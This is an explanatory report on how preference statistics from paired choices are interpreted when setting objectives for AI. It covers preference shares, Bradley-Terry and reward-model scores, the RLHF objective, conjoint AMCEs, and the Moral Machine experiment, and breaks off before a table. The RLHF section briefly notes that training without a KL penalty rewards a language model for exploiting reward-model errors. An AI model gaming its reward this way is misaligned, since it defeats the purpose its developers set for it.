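# Misreading Aggregated Preference Statistics When Setting Objectives for AI

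## Paired choices and the numbers computed from them

A paired comparison is a question about which of two options is better. In its strictest form, the forced choice, the respondent must pick one and cannot answer "equal" or "neither". Psychologists have measured attitudes this way since the 1920s. Survey researchers use the method to study what people want from candidates and policies, and AI companies use it to train chatbots. Much of its appeal is that people find it easy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that people can reliably say which of two paragraphs is better, even though few could give a paragraph a meaningful mark.

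Researchers summarize thousands of such answers as one number for each option, or for each feature an option can have. Other people then use the number to say what an AI system should value. They may read it as a probability, a measure of how much good an option does, or the will of the majority. Only some of these readings are sound. This report covers which conclusions each number supports and what happens when engineers make that number an AI system's goal.

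### One table, summarised three ways

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether to accept a job abroad, and the chatbot has three possible replies. Reply A is short and recommends a course of action. Reply B is long and makes the same recommendation. Reply C is the same as B except that it recommends nothing. Three hundred people compare each pair, with these invented results:

| Pair | Picked the first | Picked the second | Share for the first |
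|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 180 | 120 | 60% |
| A or C | 225 | 75 | 75% |
| B or C | 200 | 100 | 66.7% |

The last column holds preference shares. A preference share is the fraction of choices in which people from a stated population pick one option over another. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines the ideal version as the probability that a randomly drawn member of the population prefers one response to the other.

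The table can be summarised by the effect of an attribute. Replies B and C differ only in that B includes the recommendation. People choose B over A 40% of the time and C over A 25% of the time, so adding the recommendation raises the chance of being chosen over A by 15 percentage points. A conjoint experiment, a survey in which people choose between profiles whose attributes vary at random, yields many such differences. Their average over the other attributes and the opposing profiles is the average marginal component effect, or AMCE.

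Another summary gives each option a Bradley-Terry strength, a number fitted so that the difference between two strengths is the log-odds of the first option being chosen over the second. People pick A over C at odds of 3 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 3 is 1.10. They pick B over C at odds of 2 to 1, which gives 0.69. With C set at zero, the strengths are 1.10, 0.69 and 0. The gap of 0.41 between A and B corresponds to odds of 1.5 to 1, which is the 60% in the table. These invented shares fit the model perfectly, which real ones seldom do. The zero is arbitrary because adding the same constant to every strength changes no predicted choice (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

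The remaining summary comes from a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to score responses to prompts. If it fit this table perfectly, it might score A at 5.00, B at 4.59 and C at 3.90. The gaps are the same as before because a reward score is also a Bradley-Terry strength. But the network computes the score from the text, so it will also score a reply D, short and without a recommendation, that nobody has ever compared with anything.

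### How the score becomes a goal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses such scores to shape a chatbot's behaviour. Lambert divides it into three steps. First, engineers train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect people's comparisons between responses and fit a reward model to them. Third, the language model writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores each response, and the engineers adjust the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

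Without a brake, the last step rewards the language model for exploiting mistakes in the reward model, and it can end in degenerate text with excellent scores. Engineers therefore penalise drift away from the reference policy, which is the language model as it stood before training on the reward. In the notation of Halpern and colleagues, slightly simplified, training looks for the policy $\pi$ (a rule that gives each possible response a probability) that maximises

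$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new distribution of responses has moved from the reference policy. The tilt strength $\beta$ sets how hard training pushes toward high scores. A larger $\beta$ makes the penalty for moving away from the reference policy smaller relative to the reward. Only $r$ depends on the comparisons, so the raters' preferences can affect the language model only through this one score.

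By 2026, RLHF was one of several training stages. Lambert describes it alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which covers tasks such as mathematics where answers can be checked automatically. Human comparisons mostly shape style and the subtler preferences that are hard to quantify.

Not every comparison forces raters to pick a winner. Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous chatbots, has offered a "tie" button, and a five-point scale has a midpoint. Some early work, including Anthropic's, used an eight-point scale, which has no midpoint. According to Lambert, the researchers reduced the eight grades to a win or loss before training the reward model, so the training data didn't distinguish slight preferences from strong ones.

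### A probability, a utility, a majority

A preference share of 60% is the probability that a person drawn from the stated population, shown A and B, picks A. It is not the probability that A is the better reply, or that one particular person will pick A tomorrow. These probabilities are easy to confuse. Lambert at one point describes reward models as giving the probability that an input is "of high quality", although the formula a few lines later assigns probabilities only to pairs. The share also depends on who is in the population. The people who label training data are often contractors, and Rawat warns that a reward model fitted to the pooled labels of an unrepresentative group does not represent the preferences of society.

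Utility is a number for how much a person values an option, and the word covers several things of very different strength. Ordinal utility carries only the order of a person's preferences. If someone prefers A to B and B to C, the numbers 3, 2, 1 represent this exactly as well as 100, 2, 1. Cardinal utility is a scale on which differences also carry meaning, so that one can average it over risky outcomes. The usual way to construct it is through gambles. Say a person finds B for certain exactly as good as a lottery with a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. Put A at 1 and C at 0, and the utility of B must be

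$$u(B) = 0.7 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0 = 0.7.$$

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose choices between lotteries meet a few consistency conditions has such a scale. Like a temperature scale, it is fixed except for its zero and unit. (The 70% is a probability in the lottery, not the share of people who like B.) Lambert doubts that raters meet the conditions, since people's preferences drift and depend on how an interface displays the options.

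Adding up utilities across people further assumes that one person's utilities can be compared with another's. Multiplying one person's cardinal utilities by ten changes none of that person's choices, but it changes the group's average. The economist Kenneth Arrow held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning". Amartya Sen argued that a planner who ranks social outcomes may be justified in using such comparisons, and may even need them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* describes the dispute. Defining welfare as the average of people's cardinal utilities means accepting Sen's position.

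The majority preference between two options is the one that more than half of people prefer, however strong or weak their preferences are. Suppose that, of 100 people, 60 would each gain one unit of utility from A rather than B, and 40 would each gain five units from B rather than A. The majority prefers A, but total welfare is higher under B, because the gains from choosing B add up to 200 units and the gains from choosing A add up to 60. If each person had to choose one option, the result would be 60% for A whatever the sizes of these gains.

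Ignoring intensity is defensible when the aim is to give each person an equal say. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for two options, majority rule is the only rule that gives a result for every possible set of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike, and makes a tied or leading option the winner when a voter shifts toward it.

A Condorcet winner, named after the eighteenth-century theorist Nicolas de Condorcet, is an option that a majority prefers to each of the others, taken one at a time. With three or more options, there may be no Condorcet winner. Suppose a third of a group ranks x above y above z, another third ranks y above z above x, and the rest rank z above x above y. Then two thirds prefer x to y, two thirds prefer y to z, and two thirds prefer z to x.

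Condorcet's contemporary Jean-Charles de Borda proposed counting the size of each victory as well. An option's Borda score is its average preference share against an opponent drawn from the pool of options. For the three replies above, with each opponent equally likely:

| Reply | Against A | Against B | Against C | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 75% | 67.5% |
| B | 40% | – | 66.7% | 53.3% |
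| C | 25% | 33.3% | – | 29.2% |

An option's score depends on how often it is paired with each of the others. If B were paired with C in nine out of ten of its comparisons instead of half, its score would rise from 53.3% to 64% even if no one's preferences changed.

The candidate with the highest Borda score can also differ from the Condorcet winner. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods*, 21 voters rank four candidates. Candidate C beats every rival head to head, by 13 to 8, 11 to 10 and 14 to 7, and gets 38 of the 63 votes in those contests, or 60%. Candidate B loses to C by one vote but beats the other two 13 to 8 and 21 to 0, for 44 votes, or 70%. The Borda and Condorcet approaches both have serious advocates, and the debate between them remains unsettled after more than two centuries.

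### Where a 70/30 split comes from

Suppose people pick A over B in 70% of choices. Perhaps 70 of every 100 people firmly prefer A and 30 firmly prefer B. Or perhaps all 100 are alike, and each picks A seven times in ten, depending on their mood or which sentence they happened to notice. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) adds a kind of wavering that comes from forcing people to choose. For example, 40 people might firmly prefer A while the other 60 have no preference, cannot say so, and in effect toss a coin, so that about 30 of them also pick A.

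They proved exactly how much the share leaves open. Count each answer as +1 for A, −1 for B and 0 for no preference. Let $\mu$ be the overall average, which is 0.4 for a 70/30 split. Let $\alpha$ be the fraction of answers that would be "no preference" if people could say so, and let $\tau$ measure lasting disagreement, as the variance between people of each person's own average answer. Then every combination with

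$$0 \le \alpha \le 1 - |\mu| \quad\text{and}\quad 0 \le \tau \le 1 - \alpha - \mu^2$$

produces the same pattern of anonymous forced choices. At 70/30, hidden ties could make up anything from none to 60% of the answers, and $\tau$ could lie anywhere from 0 to 0.84. Recruiting more respondents does not narrow the range at all.

Asking differently does. One can put the same question to the same person twice, and one can allow "no preference" as an answer. Applied to the three possibilities above, the model gives:

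| What lies behind the 70/30 split | Two different people give opposite answers | One person reverses when asked again | "No preference", if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm disagreement | 42% | 0% | 0% |
| Everyone wavers | 42% | 42% | 0% |
| Hidden ties | 42% | 30% | 60% |

The gap between the two middle columns is always $\tau/2$, so asking people the same question twice measures lasting disagreement directly. The calculation assumes that people's first answers don't influence their second, so someone who remembers an answer and repeats it to be consistent will seem to have a firmer preference than they do. Saravanan and colleagues tested the theory only on simulated data.

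When people don't always pick the same option, one option can get most of the choices even though most people lean toward the other. If 45 people in 100 always pick A, and the other 55 lean slightly toward B and pick A five times in eleven, A gets 45 + 25 = 70% of the choices.

Most people's ratings of the same or equivalent items are fairly steady, but a sizeable minority are not. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a person in PRISM, a collection of people's ratings of chatbot replies, who rated the same exchange, a "Hello" and a stock greeting in return, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Among 683 pairs of near-identical items in PRISM that the same person had rated, 20% differed by 15 points or more. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, 17% of ratings on reworded but equivalent prompts differed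 by more than 30 points, while 71% stayed within 15. These rates are for ratings and may not carry over to forced choices.

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants compared pairs of responses, then repeated the comparisons three days later. Choices they had marked "slightly better" were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on the "much better" ones. The sample is small, but the result is what we would expect if people change their minds mainly about close calls.

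Consistent answers can still be ambiguous. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will repeat their own answers next week, so a repeat test will show them disagreeing again. But as Ghafouri and colleagues point out, the two raters have answered different questions.

How a developer should handle a split depends on its source. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) divides disagreement into noise, which comes from mistakes or unclear instructions, and signal, which comes from raters' own beliefs and experience. Pooling is right for noise around a common truth because, by Condorcet's jury theorem, if each person judges a factual question independently and is right more often than not, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. RLHF conventionally treats all disagreement as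 noise, and Halpern and colleagues grant that this has worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible.

When people firmly disagree over values, pooling their choices cannot recover a common truth, and a developer might personalise the system instead. Hidden ties call for further questions or a system that abstains. Saravanan and colleagues show that no procedure can reliably tell which of these approaches is right from anonymous forced choices alone. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) similarly proves that, without information about the annotators, no estimator in the broad family that includes maximum likelihood can consistently recover how widely people differ in the reward they attach to one response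 over another. The most widely used RLHF datasets help little here, because the same person has rarely judged the same output twice.

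## What a conjoint effect size measures

The AMCE is an average of many differences like the 15 percentage points that a recommendation added in the job-advice example. Marketing researchers have used conjoint experiments since the early 1970s. Many political scientists began using them after *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (Hainmueller, Hopkins and Yamamoto, 2014) introduced the AMCE and showed how to estimate it with a simple subtraction.

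One experiment shows why researchers settle for an average. In it, 311 Americans chose between pairs of invented presidential candidates, who varied in religion, education, profession, income, race, age, gender and military service. These traits allow 186,624 different candidates, and the respondents judged only 1,733 pairs, so hardly any candidate came up twice. Data this sparse can show how much military service helped candidates on average, but not how one particular candidate would fare against another.

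### One number, three averages

Let $Y_i(x, x')$ equal 1 if person $i$ picks profile $x$ over profile $x'$, and 0 otherwise. Split the profile into the attribute of interest, which is present (1) or absent (0), and everything else about the profile, $R$. Call the opposing profile $X'$. Then

$$\text{AMCE} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y_i\big((1,R),X'\big) - Y_i\big((0,R),X'\big)\,\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over respondents, the profile's other attributes, and competing profiles. *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) uses the same averages in its definition, first over respondents and competing profiles and then over the remaining attributes.

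Hainmueller and colleagues explain the average marginal component effect (AMCE) with the example of a candidate's wealth. For a candidate with particular other traits and a particular opponent, the effect of wealth is the probability that people choose the candidate if rich, minus the probability that they choose the same candidate if poor. The AMCE is the average of these differences across all combinations of other traits and opponent, weighted by how common each combination is in a distribution that the researcher has chosen.

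Nobody can observe the same person choosing in both worlds, but randomisation makes this unnecessary. If a computer assigns wealth independently of everything else, rich and poor candidates are alike on average in all other respects, and so are their opponents. The researcher can then estimate the AMCE by taking the fraction of rich candidates whom respondents chose and subtracting the same fraction for poor ones. This works as long as people's choices don't depend on the pairs they saw earlier or on which candidate appears on the left. Most earlier statistical methods for conjoint data assumed a theory of how people decide and were valid only if it was true. The AMCE needs no such theory, so it is valid whether respondents weigh every trait carefully or choose by the first one they notice. But without such a theory, nothing in the AMCE's definition connects it to anyone's utility.

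A close relative is the marginal mean, which is the share of choices won by profiles with a given level of an attribute, averaged over the same three things. The AMCE is the difference between two marginal means. In a forced choice between two profiles, the marginal means of an attribute average 50% if all its levels are equally common, so each one can be compared with an even split. An AMCE has to be measured from some baseline level, and this can mislead people who compare groups. Here are invented marginal means for replies of three lengths:

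| Group | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger users | 40% | 50% | 60% |
| Older users | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Younger and older users both choose medium replies half of the time. But with short replies as the baseline, the AMCE of medium length is +10 points among younger users and zero among older ones. With long replies as the baseline, it is −10 points among younger users and still zero among older ones. The apparent difference between the groups changes sign with the analyst's choice of baseline, even though neither group's preferences have changed. Leeper, Hobolt and Tilley (2019), in *Measuring Subgroup Preferences in Conjoint Experiments*, found examples of this problem in published articles and recommended reporting marginal means instead.

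### The effect depends on the mix of profiles

Because the AMCE averages over the other attributes, it can change when those attributes become more or less common, even if nobody's preferences change. Suppose that adding a recommendation raises a long reply's chance of being chosen by 20 points and lowers a short reply's by 4. If half of the replies are long, the AMCE is +8 points. If only one in ten is long and the opponents stay the same, the AMCE is 0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 4 = −1.6 points.

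De la Cuesta, Egami and Imai (2022) showed in *Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* that how often each attribute level appears can alter a study's conclusions. They reviewed conjoint articles published in political science journals from 2014 to 2018 and found that 88% made every level of every attribute equally common. Fewer than 4% gave a theoretical reason in the main text for their choice of distribution.

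De la Cuesta and colleagues then reanalysed a 2019 experiment by Ono and Burden in which 1,583 people each compared ten pairs of candidates. When all attribute levels were equally common, being a woman made almost no difference to candidates for Congress (an AMCE of −0.09 points). De la Cuesta and colleagues then reweighted the profiles to resemble the actual members of the 115th Congress, separately for each party. With these weights, women were at a disadvantage as Republicans and at an advantage as Democrats. For presidential candidates, reweighting made little difference, because the effect of gender hardly depended on the candidate's other traits.

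Hainmueller and colleagues warned that a researcher could pick weights that exaggerate an effect, and they asked authors to state and justify their distribution. They also recommended equal weights unless there was a strong reason to prefer others, which may help explain why so many studies use equal weights.

### From an effect to a head-to-head rate

The AMCE for female candidates compares how women and men each do against a random opponent, who may be of either sex. Bansak, Hainmueller and colleagues (2023) note in *Using Conjoint Experiments to Analyze Election Outcomes* that some applied work has confused the AMCE with the rate at which profiles with an attribute beat profiles without it. Researchers can convert an AMCE into this head-to-head rate, but the conversion depends on how the experiment pairs the profiles.

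Let $h$ be the head-to-head rate, meaning the share of choices that go to the profile with the attribute when the other profile lacks it. Suppose the attribute has two levels and the computer tosses a separate fair coin for each side. Half of the time, a profile with the attribute faces another profile that also has it. Those contests must average 50%, because whichever side wins, the winner has the attribute and so does the loser. In the other half, it wins at rate $h$. The same reasoning applies to profiles without the attribute, so the two marginal means are

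$$\text{with: } \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12 h, \qquad \text{without: } \tfrac12\cdot\tfrac12+\tfrac12(1-h).$$

Subtracting gives $\text{AMCE} = h - \tfrac12$, and therefore

$$h = 0.5 + \text{AMCE}.$$

Now suppose the designers make the two sides differ on this attribute every time. Profiles with it always face profiles without it, so the marginal means are $h$ and $1-h$. The effect is their difference, $2h - 1$, which gives

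$$h = \frac{1+\text{effect}}{2}.$$

| Head-to-head rate | Effect with independent coin tosses | Effect when the sides always differ |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 70% | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An effect of 0.2 is thus a 70% head-to-head rate with independent tosses and a 60% rate when the sides always differ. Anyone who wants to interpret a published effect has to find out how the researchers generated the pairs. (This matters for the Moral Machine experiment, the subject of the next section.)

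Two papers can report different quantities as the "AMCE" for the same attribute, using the same answers. In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) prefer to treat the whole pair as the unit of analysis, and they call the more common quantities "profile-level". Their marginal mean for "an incumbent against a newcomer" is a head-to-head rate, and their AMCE compares one kind of match-up with another, such as an incumbent's race with a race for an open seat.

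When an attribute has three or more levels, the AMCE does not determine the head-to-head rate. Suppose a chatbot's tone can be formal, neutral or joking, each equally common. People split evenly between formal and neutral replies and between neutral and joking ones, but they pick formal over joking 80% of the time. The marginal mean is (50 + 50 + 80)/3 = 60% for formal replies and 50% for neutral ones. The AMCE of formal over neutral is +10 points, even though people split evenly between the two. The difference comes entirely from comparisons with joking replies.

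The number of levels an attribute has also limits how large its effect can be. Ganter (2021), in *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments*, proves that if all $K$ levels are equally common, an AMCE must lie between $-(1-1/K)$ and $1-1/K$. The AMCE for a two-level attribute cannot exceed 0.5 even if everyone always votes based on that attribute, while the AMCE for a six-level attribute can reach 0.83. Ranking attributes by their largest AMCEs can therefore favour the ones that happen to have more levels.

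### An effect is not an exchange rate

AMCEs for different attributes are all measured in percentage points, which makes it tempting to trade them off against each other. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026), in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?*, asked 1,919 American job seekers to make eight choices each between AI systems for screening job applications. Cutting the share of qualified applicants whom the system wrongly rejected from 30% to 10% raised a system's chance of being chosen by 28.5 percentage points. Having a human make the decision, instead of the AI alone, raised it by 27.2 points, and the two effects were statistically indistinguishable.

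Wang and colleagues write that the differences between their effects are "not marginal rates of substitution", meaning the rates at which a person would willingly swap one good for another. The differences therefore don't show that applicants would accept 20 more wrongful rejections per hundred qualified people in return for a human decision.

A small invented population shows why. Applicants choose between two systems that may differ in whether a human decides and whether errors are rare or frequent, with both levels of each attribute equally common. Half of the applicants prioritize having a human decide and use the error rate only to break ties. The other half do the opposite. An attribute's AMCE is 0.5 among people who prioritize it and 0.25 among those who use it as a tie-breaker, because for them it matters only in the half of contests where the systems match on the other attribute.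 Averaged over everyone, both AMCEs are 0.375. Yet no applicant regards the two as an even swap, since half would not give up the human for any reduction in errors on offer and the rest would do so for even the smallest.

### When the average and the majority disagree

The AMCE combines the direction of each person's preference with its intensity, so a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones. A positive AMCE therefore does not mean that most people prefer the attribute. *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?* (Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik, 2022) centres its critique of the method on this point. According to Bansak and colleagues, the argument led Abramson and colleagues to conclude that the AMCE is largely uninformative about the questions that interest political scientists.

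Bansak and colleagues accept the mathematics, and their illustration makes it easy to check. Candidates may have any combination of three attributes, A, B and C, and each of three types of voter ranks the eight possible candidates from best (1) to worst (8). They suppose, for example, that the types make up 30%, 40% and 30% of voters.

| Candidate has | Type 1 (30%) | Type 2 (40%) | Type 3 (30%) |
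|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| A and B | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| A and C | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| A only | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| B and C | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| B only | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| C only | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| None | 8 | 7 | 3 |

Type 1 voters rank every candidate with A above every candidate without it. The other 70% prefer candidates without A, but they care more about B and C, and they consider A only when the candidates are otherwise identical.

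Let all eight candidates be equally common. Moving down one place in a voter's ranking then means losing to one more of the eight possible opponents, which costs an eighth of that voter's choices. For type 1, candidates with A have an average rank of 2.5 and the rest have an average rank of 6.5, so the effect of A is 4/8 = +0.5. For each of the other types, the average ranks are 5 with A and 4 without, so the effect is −1/8 = −0.125. Over all voters, the AMCE of A is

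$$0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.7 \times (-0.125) = +0.0625.$$

The head-to-head rate should therefore be 56.25%, and we can confirm this by counting. There are 16 ways to pair a candidate who has A with one who lacks it. Type 1 voters choose the candidate with A in all 16, and voters of each other type do so in 6. The rate is therefore 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 6/16 = 0.5625.

That 56.25% is an average share of the vote. The candidate with A wins a majority in 10 of the 16 contests, or 62.5%. In four contests the candidates differ only in A, and the candidate with A loses each one 70 to 30. The candidate with A wins 10 of the other 12, because the voters who mildly dislike A split over B and C while type 1 voters keep voting for the candidate with A.

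The gap between the average and the majority can grow much wider in a larger design. Suppose there are eight two-level attributes instead of three, all equally common and independent. A person who uses A only as the final tie-breaker, and prefers candidates without it, contributes an effect of −1/256. A person who always chooses the candidate with A contributes +1/2. A group of fewer than 1% of respondents who always choose on A is then enough to make the AMCE positive, even if everyone else prefers candidates without A. This is an extreme case, and real respondents rarely follow such strict rules. But the sign of an AMCE alone places almost no limit on how large a majority might have the opposite preference.

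### The case for the AMCE

Bansak and colleagues' defence is that combining direction with intensity is exactly what a student of elections should want. They begin by showing which voting rule the AMCE resembles. Writing $b(1,R)$ for the Borda score of a profile with the attribute (its average share against a random opponent) and $b(0,R)$ for that of its twin without it, the definition of the AMCE becomes

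$$\text{AMCE} = \mathbb{E}_R\big[\,b(1,R) - b(0,R)\,\big].$$

Bansak and colleagues count victories instead of shares, so in their version the two sides are proportional rather than equal. Abramson and colleagues had already proved the result for independent attributes whose levels are equally common. Bansak and colleagues extended it to any mix of profiles, as long as researchers draw the two profiles in each pair independently. An experiment fails this condition if the two profiles always differ on the attribute, because profiles with the attribute then face a different pool of opponents from profiles without it.

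Their main argument is that if a survey's respondents represent the voters and its profiles represent the candidates, the AMCE is the attribute's average effect on a candidate's share of the vote. An AMCE of −0.02 for being male means that men receive two percentage points less of the vote, on average, than otherwise similar women. This holds whatever the structure of voters' preferences. It also matches what most researchers want to know. Of 82 articles about voting that Bansak and colleagues reviewed, 87% studied vote shares or the individual choices that make them up.

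Their example of handedness shows what can go wrong when one ignores intensity. Suppose everyone would prefer a candidate with the same dominant hand as their own, all else equal. Because most people are right-handed, the majority for right-handed candidates might be larger than the majority for any policy. It would hardly affect an election, though, because real candidates differ in ways that voters care about far more. Now suppose nine in ten voters prefer right-handers, but every voter uses handedness only to break ties after seven other two-level attributes. The AMCE of right-handedness is then 0.8/256, or about 0.3 percentage points. That figure is more useful than the 90% for predicting elections.

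They also argue that a typical conjoint experiment cannot measure the fraction of people who prefer an attribute, because that would require classifying each respondent separately and each one answers only a few questions. Take a type 2 voter from the table, who mildly prefers candidates without A and picks them in 62.5% of contests against candidates with A. In an eight-question survey, about four questions would present that contrast. This voter would choose the candidate without A in most of those four only 52% of the time. The choices would split evenly a third of the time, and would mostly favor candidates with A the other 15%. Adding respondents does not make any of these individual classifications more reliable. Bansak and colleagues suggest that researchers who want this fraction should ask people about the attribute directly.

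Estimating how an attribute changes the chance of winning an election is also difficult, but more feasible. With eight two-level attributes, there are more than 16,000 possible contests between a man and a woman. A thousand people answering 20 questions each would give roughly one choice per contest, which is far too few to tell who would win each one. Researchers can fill the gaps with a statistical model, and simulations suggest that this can work, but the model requires assumptions about how people choose that the AMCE does not.

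The two sides of this debate agree on what the AMCE is but disagree about which question is worth asking. Bansak and colleagues make a strong case for the AMCE when the question is about vote shares, but that case does not necessarily apply to writing a rule for a machine. If the rule is meant for situations that differ in only one respect, the relevant contests are the four that A loses by 70 to 30, and the AMCE has the wrong sign. If the situations will differ in many respects and resemble those in the experiment, the AMCE is a better guide.

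"Intensity" here also means only how often an attribute overrides the others in the experiment. A voter for whom A is a matter of survival and a voter who just checks A first both contribute 0.5. If researchers remove B and C from the survey, a mild dislike of A counts as much as a strong one, because no other attribute is left to override it.

### Ganter's average component preference

Ganter objects to the AMCE on different grounds. Conjoint experiments can predict the result of a selection process, such as an election, or measure what people prefer. Contests between two candidates who share an attribute are worth including when predicting an election, because such contests happen. But they give no information about whether people like the attribute. As the derivation of $h$ showed, the candidates' average win rate in these contests is 50% whatever people think, which pulls the AMCE toward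 zero.

Ganter's alternative, the average component preference (ACP), leaves those contests out. It is the rate at which profiles with one level of an attribute beat profiles with a different level, minus one half. If there are several other levels, it averages over them. An ACP of zero means that the level wins half of its contests against the alternatives, and the possible range is −0.5 to +0.5 however many levels there are. For a two-level attribute, the ACP is $h - 0.5$, so a 70% head-to-head rate gives an ACP of 0.2 whether the experiment assigns the two profiles' levels independently or always makes them differ.

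The ACP does not solve the problem that Abramson and colleagues raised. When a two-level attribute is assigned by independent fair coin tosses, the ACP equals the AMCE, so in the three-type example the ACP of A is also +0.0625, even though 70% of voters prefer candidates without A. Bansak and colleagues point out that the ACP, like the AMCE, combines direction and intensity.

Ganter also reviewed 61 forced-choice conjoint articles in six political science journals and found none that asked purely about the outcome of a selection process. Most asked about preferences and the rest were mixed, yet almost all relied on AMCEs or closely related numbers. Bansak and colleagues found 87%, but they looked at articles about voting in general, most of which did not have to be conjoint studies. Ganter's sample is better evidence of how researchers use conjoint experiments, and it suggests that many ask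 about preferences but report a measure of selection outcomes.

### Unsteady answers

People's inconsistency affects all of these quantities. Clayton and colleagues repeated the data collection for eight prominent conjoint studies, in thirteen surveys with 9,472 respondents. When respondents saw the same pair of profiles again a few moments later, they picked the same profile only about 75% of the time.

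Clayton and colleagues treat each reversal as a mistake. In their model, every respondent has a definite preference between any two profiles, but with some probability $\tau$ reports the opposite. If $\tau$ is the same for every question and mistakes are independent, the chance of giving the same answer twice is $(1-\tau)^2 + \tau^2$. Setting this to 0.75 gives $\tau \approx 0.15$. Each observed effect is then $1 - 2\tau \approx 0.71$ times the true one, so a true AMCE of 0.20 would appear as 0.14. Their correction uses how often respondents give the same answer when a question is repeated. It often strengthens results, but can also weaken them or reverse their sign.

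Some reversals may instead come from hidden ties, as in the 70/30 split discussed earlier. Someone who has no preference has no true choice to recover, so a correction that assumes one will overstate how much people care. The correction is also unnecessary if the aim is to predict what people will click on, including their mistakes.

### Conjoint studies of AI

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, ran a conjoint experiment with 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Respondents compared proposals for regulating AI that put safety or innovation first, relied on governments or companies, and operated nationally or internationally. The marginal mean for safety was 12 percentage points higher than for innovation, about four times the gap for either of the other two attributes.

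Lundgren and Tallberg correctly describe marginal means as averages over all possible designs, but then report that "citizens" prefer safety over innovation, which a reader could easily take to mean most citizens. If the survey software drew each proposal's objective by an independent coin toss, the 12-point gap implies that safety-first proposals won about 62% of their contests with innovation-first ones. If the two proposals always had different objectives, safety-first proposals won 56%. Neither figure is the share of citizens who prefer safety. Most citizens may well prefer it, but that can't be inferred from these averages.

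The survey also collected ratings, which measure how favorably people view each option, not just which one they choose. Even the less popular options scored above the midpoint of a seven-point scale, so people who pick the safety-first proposal may also be content with the other one.

AMCEs can also be used to judge whether AI can imitate people. *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences* (2026) evaluates whether synthetic agents can replace human participants in conjoint experiments, and it carefully defines the AMCE as an effect averaged over a given joint distribution of the other attributes. Matching human AMCEs would not show that the agents reproduce how preferences are distributed among people. In the three-type example, a simulated population in which everyone mildly favours A could reproduce the AMCE of +0.0625 for A, even though 70% of the real voters are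 against it.

Wang and colleagues are the most explicit about what their numbers mean. They report both AMCEs and marginal means and state that neither is a majority preference, citing Abramson and colleagues for the point that an AMCE can differ from the majority even in sign. They drew the levels of each attribute independently and with equal chances, apart from excluding identical pairs, so the conversion for independent coin tosses applies almost exactly to their two-level features:

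| Feature of the hiring system | AMCE | Head-to-head rate against systems without it |
|---|---|---|
| Human review after a rejection | 0.156 | 66% |
| Option of a human evaluation from the start | 0.129 | 63% |
| Meaningful explanation | 0.128 | 63% |
| Independent bias audit | 0.068 | 57% |

The 57% for a bias audit could occur if nearly every applicant wants one but most care more about other features, or if a minority insist on an audit and the majority would slightly rather do without. To tell which is closer to the truth, Wang and colleagues would need to ask applicants directly whether they want the audit if the rest of the system stayed the same.

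## The Moral Machine's effect sizes as rules for machines

The Moral Machine is a website where visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill when its brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed the answers as a conjoint experiment and presented the resulting AMCEs as evidence of how the public wants such cars to behave. Other researchers now use the same numbers to score the moral judgment of language models.

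### The experiment

Between June 2016 and December 2017, 2.3 million people made 39.6 million decisions on the Moral Machine website. In each dilemma, a self-driving car must kill one of two groups. Each group has one to five characters, from a cast of 20 that includes a girl, an elderly man, an executive, a homeless person and a dog. Visitors see the question "What should the self-driving car do?" and must choose one of the two outcomes.

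A session contains 13 dilemmas. Twelve test six traits of the groups, with two dilemmas each for species, number, age, social status, fitness and gender. Three other factors vary at random throughout: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. The thirteenth dilemma is completely random.

Awad and colleagues used answers from people who found the site themselves, instead of drawing a sample. These visitors were mostly male, college-educated and in their twenties or thirties. Reweighting the American answers to match census data on age, gender, income and education hardly changed the effects. But reweighting assumes, for example, that the older women who visited the site think like the older women who didn't.

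*The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences* (Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair, 2024) lists all nine effects. The last column of the table below converts each one into a rate of choice.

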